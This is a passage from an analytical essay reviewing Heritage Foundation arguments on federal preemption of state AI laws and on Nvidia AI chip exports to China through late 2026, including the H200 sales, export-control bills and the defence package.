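Four days later his colleague Autumn Dorsey argued in *You Don't Beat China by Letting Big Tech Run Wild* (2025) that Congress should pass federal standards first and only then preempt the state laws that conflict with them. She reasoned that Americans, unlike people in China, cannot be made to use AI and have to trust it before they will use it. She cited a survey in which 81% of respondents said they would be more willing to trust AI if laws governed its responsible use. Such answers are only weak evidence of what people would do, and they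 don't show that the laws have to come from the states. In Americans for Prosperity's *Urging Federal Preemption of Certain State Laws and Regulations* (2026), a coalition of free-market groups asked for the opposite order, with Congress temporarily preempting certain state laws "while a durable national framework is developed".

Jipping and Malcolm, then two of Heritage's senior lawyers, asked whether the order was constitutional. Since Congress had passed no AI law for state laws to conflict with, they expected the administration to rely on the dormant commerce clause, a doctrine that stops states from unduly restricting trade with one another even when Congress has not acted. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross*, the Supreme Court said the core of that doctrine is a ban on laws that favour a state's own businesses over outsiders, and it refused to strike down state laws merely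 because they raise costs elsewhere. Jipping and Malcolm wrote that state AI laws treat in-state and out-of-state businesses alike.

Thierer had told Congress that a state law may be unconstitutional if its burden on interstate commerce substantially outweighs its local benefits. The two positions are compatible, but a court would have to apply his test to each law separately, and he advised Congress not to wait for those rulings.

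The two lawyers thought that the task force could plausibly challenge some laws, such as those that force a model to alter truthful answers. They worried most about the order's vaguest targets, laws that are "onerous", "excessive" or "inconsistent" with national policy, because the order's reach would depend on how officials defined those words. Hodges and Cochrane had made the same complaint about the plan. Under a broad definition, a state might lose broadband money over a law well within its powers. Morrison Foerster doubted that such a penalty was lawful, since a funding condition must relate to the programme's purpose and not coerce the state. In 1987 the Supreme Court let Congress tie 5% of highway money to the drinking age, but in 2012 it struck down a threat to all of a state's Medicaid money.

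Still, Jipping and Malcolm called a national framework "possible, even laudable". They wanted it to allow state laws that protect children, such as the Texas law requiring age checks on pornographic websites, which the Supreme Court had upheld.

The order achieved less than either side might have expected. Andy Jung, a lawyer at the technology policy group TechFreedom, reported for the Washington Legal Foundation in June 2026 that the Commerce Department had still not published its list, three months after the deadline. The task force's one success was in Colorado, where xAI, the company in Hodges and Cochrane's example, sued in April to block the state's AI law. The Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, and Colorado agreed the same day to pause enforcement. Its legislators then moved to replace the law with a narrower one. Other states kept legislating, but Levy (2026), in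 *Trump tried to block state AI regulations*, found that they had given up some broader bills for more targeted ones, on subjects such as children's use of chatbots and employers' use of AI.

### The 2026 proposals

On 20 March 2026 the White House published the legislative proposal that the order had called for, the *National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2026). It asks Congress to preempt state AI laws that impose "undue burdens". One target is state regulation of AI development. Hickok took this to mean laws like California's Senate Bill 53, which imposes safety and transparency duties on large AI companies. States would keep their zoning powers and their "generally applicable laws protecting children".

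That last phrase revived the dispute over laws that specifically mention AI. Child-safety advocates told The Daily Signal that any state law mentioning AI or algorithms might not count as generally applicable, and so might be preempted. A state could then punish someone who used a chatbot to produce abuse images, but perhaps not require chatbot companies to check users' ages. Cochrane, whom the article identified as a Heritage expert, warned that preemption could keep states from dealing with harms to children. He called the states the people's "first and best line of defense against Big Tech".

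His remark, quoted in a news story, is the closest thing to a Heritage response to the framework, but it is not an institutional position. Within a month, *This Senator Penned First Draft of Trump’s Federal AI Guidebook* (Mitchell, 2026) identified him as speaking for the Institute for Family Studies. Heritage does not appear to have published a formal view of the framework or of the two main bills that came with it.

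Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, proposed a bill close to what Heritage's Hodges and Dorsey had asked for. It would set a federal floor on child safety, which states could exceed, and give chatbot developers the duty to protect children. A draft bill by Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, would bar states for three years from "specifically regulating the development of any artificial intelligence model". According to *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* (Mitchell, 2026), it would not affect state laws on what happens once a model is in use.

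The Obernolte–Trahan draft would avoid the faults of length and scope that Hodges and Cochrane found in the moratorium. It would displace some of the California rules that Cochrane disliked and leave Utah's notice and most chatbot laws in place. But it contained no protections for children, which Obernolte wanted to leave to a separate bill, so Dorsey could fairly have objected that the standards she cared about would come second.

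Neither bill had resolved the issue by the midterm elections. In *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach*, Londono (2026) expected members of the next Congress to seek heavier AI regulation, which would then need enough votes to override a veto from a president who wants light regulation.

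## China: the plan's own words used against chip sales

Heritage's staff criticised the AI Action Plan's position on state laws, but they agreed with its position on chip exports and criticised the administration for departing from it.

### Two aims, and a rule that Trump withdrew

In the plan's third pillar, the White House proposed to spread American AI by exporting the "full AI technology stack" to countries that join an American AI alliance (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China*, 2025). To that end, Trump's export order is meant to help American companies supply countries that want their own AI data centres with chips, models and software that work together, before a Chinese company such as Huawei does.

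The White House wrote that denying adversaries advanced compute "is a matter of both geostrategic competition and national security". Selling chips to China spreads American technology, as selling them to Japan does, but only the sales to China supply the rival the plan is about.

Jeff Smith, director of Heritage's Asian Studies Center, and Bryan Burack, then a senior policy adviser there, had asked for both things five weeks before the plan came out. *Trump Must Protect American AI From China* (Smith and Burack 2025) called for a replacement for the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in its last week. The rule divided countries into three groups, according to the Congressional Research Service. The United States and 18 close partners needed no licence for advanced chips. Most other countries could expect to get licences, up to a limit on total computing power, while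 China, Russia and North Korea could expect a refusal. The rule also restricted Chinese companies' use of advanced chips through cloud services in other countries. The Trump administration withdrew it in May 2025, saying it was too burdensome and likely to alienate partners.

Smith and Burack agreed that the rule had needed "substantial reworking", but they thought it urgent to replace it. Trump had just announced sales of tens of billions of dollars' worth of AI chips to Gulf states, and they said that the Emirati technology giant G42 had deep ties to Huawei. They asked him to attach strong security conditions to the sales but did not ask him to cancel them.

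Heritage hoped only that export controls would slow China's progress "for at least a few years". The money China spends on evading the controls doesn't support even that modest claim. Heritage took this spending as a sign that the controls work, but if the evasion succeeds, it is a sign that they don't.

### From the H20 to the H200

Nvidia, the American company that leads the world AI chip market, has repeatedly designed weaker chips for China that fall just below American export limits. One of them, the H20, is a version of its H100 with fewer cores and is better suited to running AI models than to training them. In April 2025 the Commerce Department began requiring a licence to sell the H20 to China, which in practice stopped the sales. Nvidia took a charge of over $5 billion, according to Brookings' *How overly aggressive bans on AI chip exports to China can backfire* (2025).

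Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, lobbied Trump in person. In July, the month the plan was released, the company announced that the government had promised it licences after all. In August Trump agreed to speed up the licences in return for 15% of the revenue from H20 sales. The Congressional Research Service pointed to two possible legal obstacles: the Constitution forbids federal taxes on exports, and a statute bars the Commerce Department's export office from charging fees for licences.

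In December 2025 Trump allowed sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. His officials approve licences case by case, and the government takes 25%, as CSIS's *Export Controls* explains. Nvidia's supplier makes the chips in Taiwan, so they go first to the United States, where the government collects the 25% as a tariff, and then to China. Trump left the ban on Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips in place.

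### Smith and Burack's replies

By October 2025 Nvidia was working on another chip for China, the Blackwell-generation B30A. In *Supercharging China's AI Capabilities Would Be a Mistake*, Smith and Burack (2025) answered three claims by supporters of chip sales.

Smith and Burack rejected the claim that the chips on offer were too weak to matter because Nvidia kept better ones for American customers. They replied that the right comparison is with what Chinese companies can get at home, and that the B30A would be far more powerful than anything widely available there. Their argument is persuasive, and the H800, another chip that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, is a precedent. DeepSeek, whose R1 model had alarmed Heritage's technology staff that March, used the H800 for its language model, according to the Congressional Research Service.

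Supporters also claimed that Chinese chips were already as good as American ones, so the controls had failed. Smith and Burack answered with production figures for 2025. A Commerce Department official had put Huawei's output at 200,000 advanced AI chips, and other estimates were closer to 1 million. These figures amount to between 2% and 10% of Nvidia's output of roughly 10 million.

That comparison is rough. They count "advanced" chips for Huawei but "AI-capable" chips for Nvidia, which exaggerates the gap if Nvidia's total includes weaker products. But counting chips ignores how much work each one can do, so it probably understates Nvidia's lead.

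In *Nvidia China Chip Controls Undermined by Smuggling*, Mills (2026) puts Chinese makers' share of China's AI server market at 41% in 2025 and Nvidia's at 55%, down from about 95% in 2022. The source is a minor news site, and because both governments partly closed the market to Nvidia, these shares can't confirm or disprove anyone's production figures. But if the shares are even roughly right, Smith and Burack overstated their case when they wrote that Chinese companies had no domestic competitor to turn to.

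Their better evidence comes from DeepSeek, whose founder, Liang Wenfeng, had said that money was never the company's problem and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem". DeepSeek later delayed a model because it had technical trouble training it on Chinese chips. Smith and Burack admitted that China might triple its output of advanced chips in 2026, but argued that controls only had to prolong the American lead through a critical period.

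The remaining claim was that sales would keep China "addicted" to American technology. Smith and Burack called this fanciful. China had spent over $150 billion since 2014 on building its own chip industry, and Xi Jinping had told officials in 2025 to make the country self-reliant in AI. Beijing had also barred Chinese companies from buying the H20 after Washington allowed the sales. The Congressional Research Service also dates China's national chip policy to 2014, four years before the United States began to tighten its controls, so the controls can't have started the drive for self-sufficiency, though they may have sped it up.

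Smith and Burack also argued that Nvidia could not meet demand at home, and that each production run of B30A chips for China would use resources that American and allied buyers needed. Thomas Howell, a trade lawyer writing for CSIS, rejected a similar argument about the H200. He wrote that Nvidia's supplier makes the H200 and the new Vera Rubin with different manufacturing processes and packaging, so stopping one would not produce more of the other. His point holds for the H200 but is weaker against Smith and Burack, who were writing about the B30A, a Blackwell chip, when American companies were buying Blackwell chips as fast as they could.

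### The case for selling

Brookings published a better argument for sales than the one about addiction, because it does not depend on Beijing giving up its ambitions. Nvidia's sales to Chinese companies take customers from Huawei. Huawei will invest in AI chips whatever Washington does, but it will invest more if an American ban gives it the whole Chinese market.

The commentary also considers markets outside China, on the premise that future AI systems will increasingly divide their work between data centres and "edge" devices, such as phones, cars and factory machines. Huawei already sells huge numbers of these devices in Latin America, the Middle East and Africa. Countries there will still buy American chips for their data centres as long as those chips are clearly better. If Huawei's chips become nearly as good, its devices give those countries a reason to buy everything from Huawei.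 The United States could then keep its lead at home but lose the foreign markets that the plan's export programme is supposed to win. Brookings therefore favoured selling China highly capable chips, though not the best ones.

Smith and Burack only partly answered this. They showed that the Chinese government would pay for self-sufficiency in any case, but not that Huawei would earn as much from private customers if those customers could buy from Nvidia.

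The administration made a similar case. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said in July 2025 that the United States should sell China enough chips to get its developers addicted to American technology, but withhold the best ones. When Trump allowed sales of the H200, he stressed that the deal excluded Blackwell and Rubin and would support American jobs. Huang appealed to patriotism, telling an interviewer in April 2026 that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

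Trump also had a bargaining reason to allow chip sales. China controls much of the world's supply of rare earth magnets, and in July 2025 the Commerce Department dropped its licence requirement for chip-design software after Beijing agreed to resume licensing magnet exports. Strict limits on chip sales could deprive American manufacturers of materials they need. Smith and Burack do not weigh that risk in their October article. The Congressional Research Service reported that some former officials objected, saying the United States used to refuse to trade national security decisions for commercial concessions.

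Beijing's next moves weakened both sides' predictions. In January 2026 Chinese customs officials told agents that H200 chips were "not permitted" to enter the country, and the government told technology companies to halt their orders, according to CSIS. The government later let in a few. Smith and Burack had been right that Beijing would not accept dependence, and if Beijing decides what Chinese companies buy, American sales can do little to deprive Huawei of customers. But the sales could hardly give Chinese AI a large boost while China was turning away most of the chips.

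### The plan as an argument against the president

Trump was considering Nvidia's request to sell the H200 chip to China when Smith (2025) called the sale "a colossal mistake" in *Don't Feed the Beast*, an opinion piece published in The Daily Signal on 8 December 2025. The H200 was far more powerful than anything China could make and several times more powerful than the best chip it could legally buy from the United States. Smith wrote that the administration's own plan "rightly argues" for denying adversaries advanced compute, and ended by saying he trusted Trump to refuse.

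Smith objected that the chip sales would contradict the plan, with which he found no fault. This was a tactful objection for an ally of the president, since Smith could ask Trump to follow his own policy instead of adopting Heritage's. Trump approved the sales that month anyway.

The quotation is good evidence of the plan's aim, but it does not specify which chips count as advanced. The administration could answer that the H200 was a generation behind Nvidia's best. Smith also quoted the plan's line that "whoever has the largest AI ecosystem will set global standards", which Huang could have quoted in favour of selling. Smith's reading is still the better one, because the White House offered its exports to countries that join an American alliance, and China is not a candidate to join.

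Smith presented his view as Heritage's own, citing its 2023 paper on a "New Cold War" with China, which had already called for limits on Chinese access to technology with military uses. He also said Washington would have to re-evaluate the controls if China could make competitive chips at a comparable scale and reliability. The market shares Mills reports are not enough to show that China can, because Chinese companies may buy a worse chip when they can't get a better one.

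### Heritage Action's campaign and the 2026 bills

Heritage Action took the argument to Congress. Its undated campaign page, Heritage Action's *Stop Giving China Our Chips!*, asks supporters to press their members of Congress to back three bills:

- **The Chip Security Act** would require location tracking for advanced AI chips sold abroad, to keep smugglers from moving them to China.
- **The AI Overwatch Act** would put American buyers ahead of foreign ones and give Congress oversight of chip sales to adversaries, much as it has over arms sales.
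- **The MATCH Act** would push allies to stop selling China the machines that make advanced chips, and would let Washington penalise those that refused.

Much of this is close to the AI Action Plan, which proposed exploring location checks on chips, closing gaps in the controls on chip-making equipment, and pressing allies to match American rules.

Daniel West, who lobbies the House for Heritage Action, argued in May 2026 that Congress should consider all three for the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. In *Why Are We Arming Our Adversary in the AI Race?*, West (2026) answered conservatives who see export controls as a breach of free-market principles by pointing out that in 1949 the United States and its allies set up controls that kept American companies from selling strategic aviation parts to the Soviet Union. He also wrote that the AI Overwatch Act would codify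 Trump's "prohibition" on selling China the Blackwell, Rubin and H200 chips, but Trump had lifted the ban on the H200 five months earlier. The bill as West described it would therefore have reversed the president's policy on that chip.

H200 sales grew slowly at first. In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told Congress that exports had been "minimal", according to AsiaOne's *US official says Nvidia has begun shipping powerful H200 AI chips* (2026). James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries had reached the Chinese companies ByteDance and Tencent by late August, but that most of the chips Washington had licensed for them had to stay outside mainland China. Nvidia then sold China $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's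 *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

A scandal ended the trade in November. Huang resigned after scrutiny of his ties to a Chinese executive who had run Megaspeed, a Singapore company that officials suspect of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Newsday's *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access to American AI* (2026) describes a rule on remote access that the Commerce Department issued on 16 November. The rule requires overseas data centres that serve Chinese companies to identify their end users, and it adds licensing requirements for chip sales to Malaysia, Singapore and three other countries. Smith and Burack had warned about rented computing power 17 months earlier, though they had wanted a global framework. On 17 November Nvidia said it would stop selling the H200 in China, and Huang returned as chief executive within days.

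The scandal also helped the three bills. Nvidia, with White House support, had got a similar measure removed from the defence bill in 2025. On 3 December 2026 Tim Scott, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee, backed tighter chip controls for the first time, according to Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). His approval was the last that congressional leaders needed to add the three bills to the defence package, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026).

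Some conservatives still objected. In *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA*, published on the conservative site Townhall, Tiahrt (2026) argued that the chip provisions would harm the American industry. Mueller, in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder*, warned that controls on computing power cannot work without spreading to ever more of the digital economy. The new rule for data centres in third countries is an example of that spread, although Heritage would call it closing a loophole.

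Congress had not passed the package by 4 December. Faisal reported that the agreed version would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China for at least 18 months and give Congress 30 days to block licences for other advanced chips. It would not ban the H200, which Smith had asked Trump to withhold. The administration could still license Nvidia to resume H200 sales unless Congress blocked the licence.
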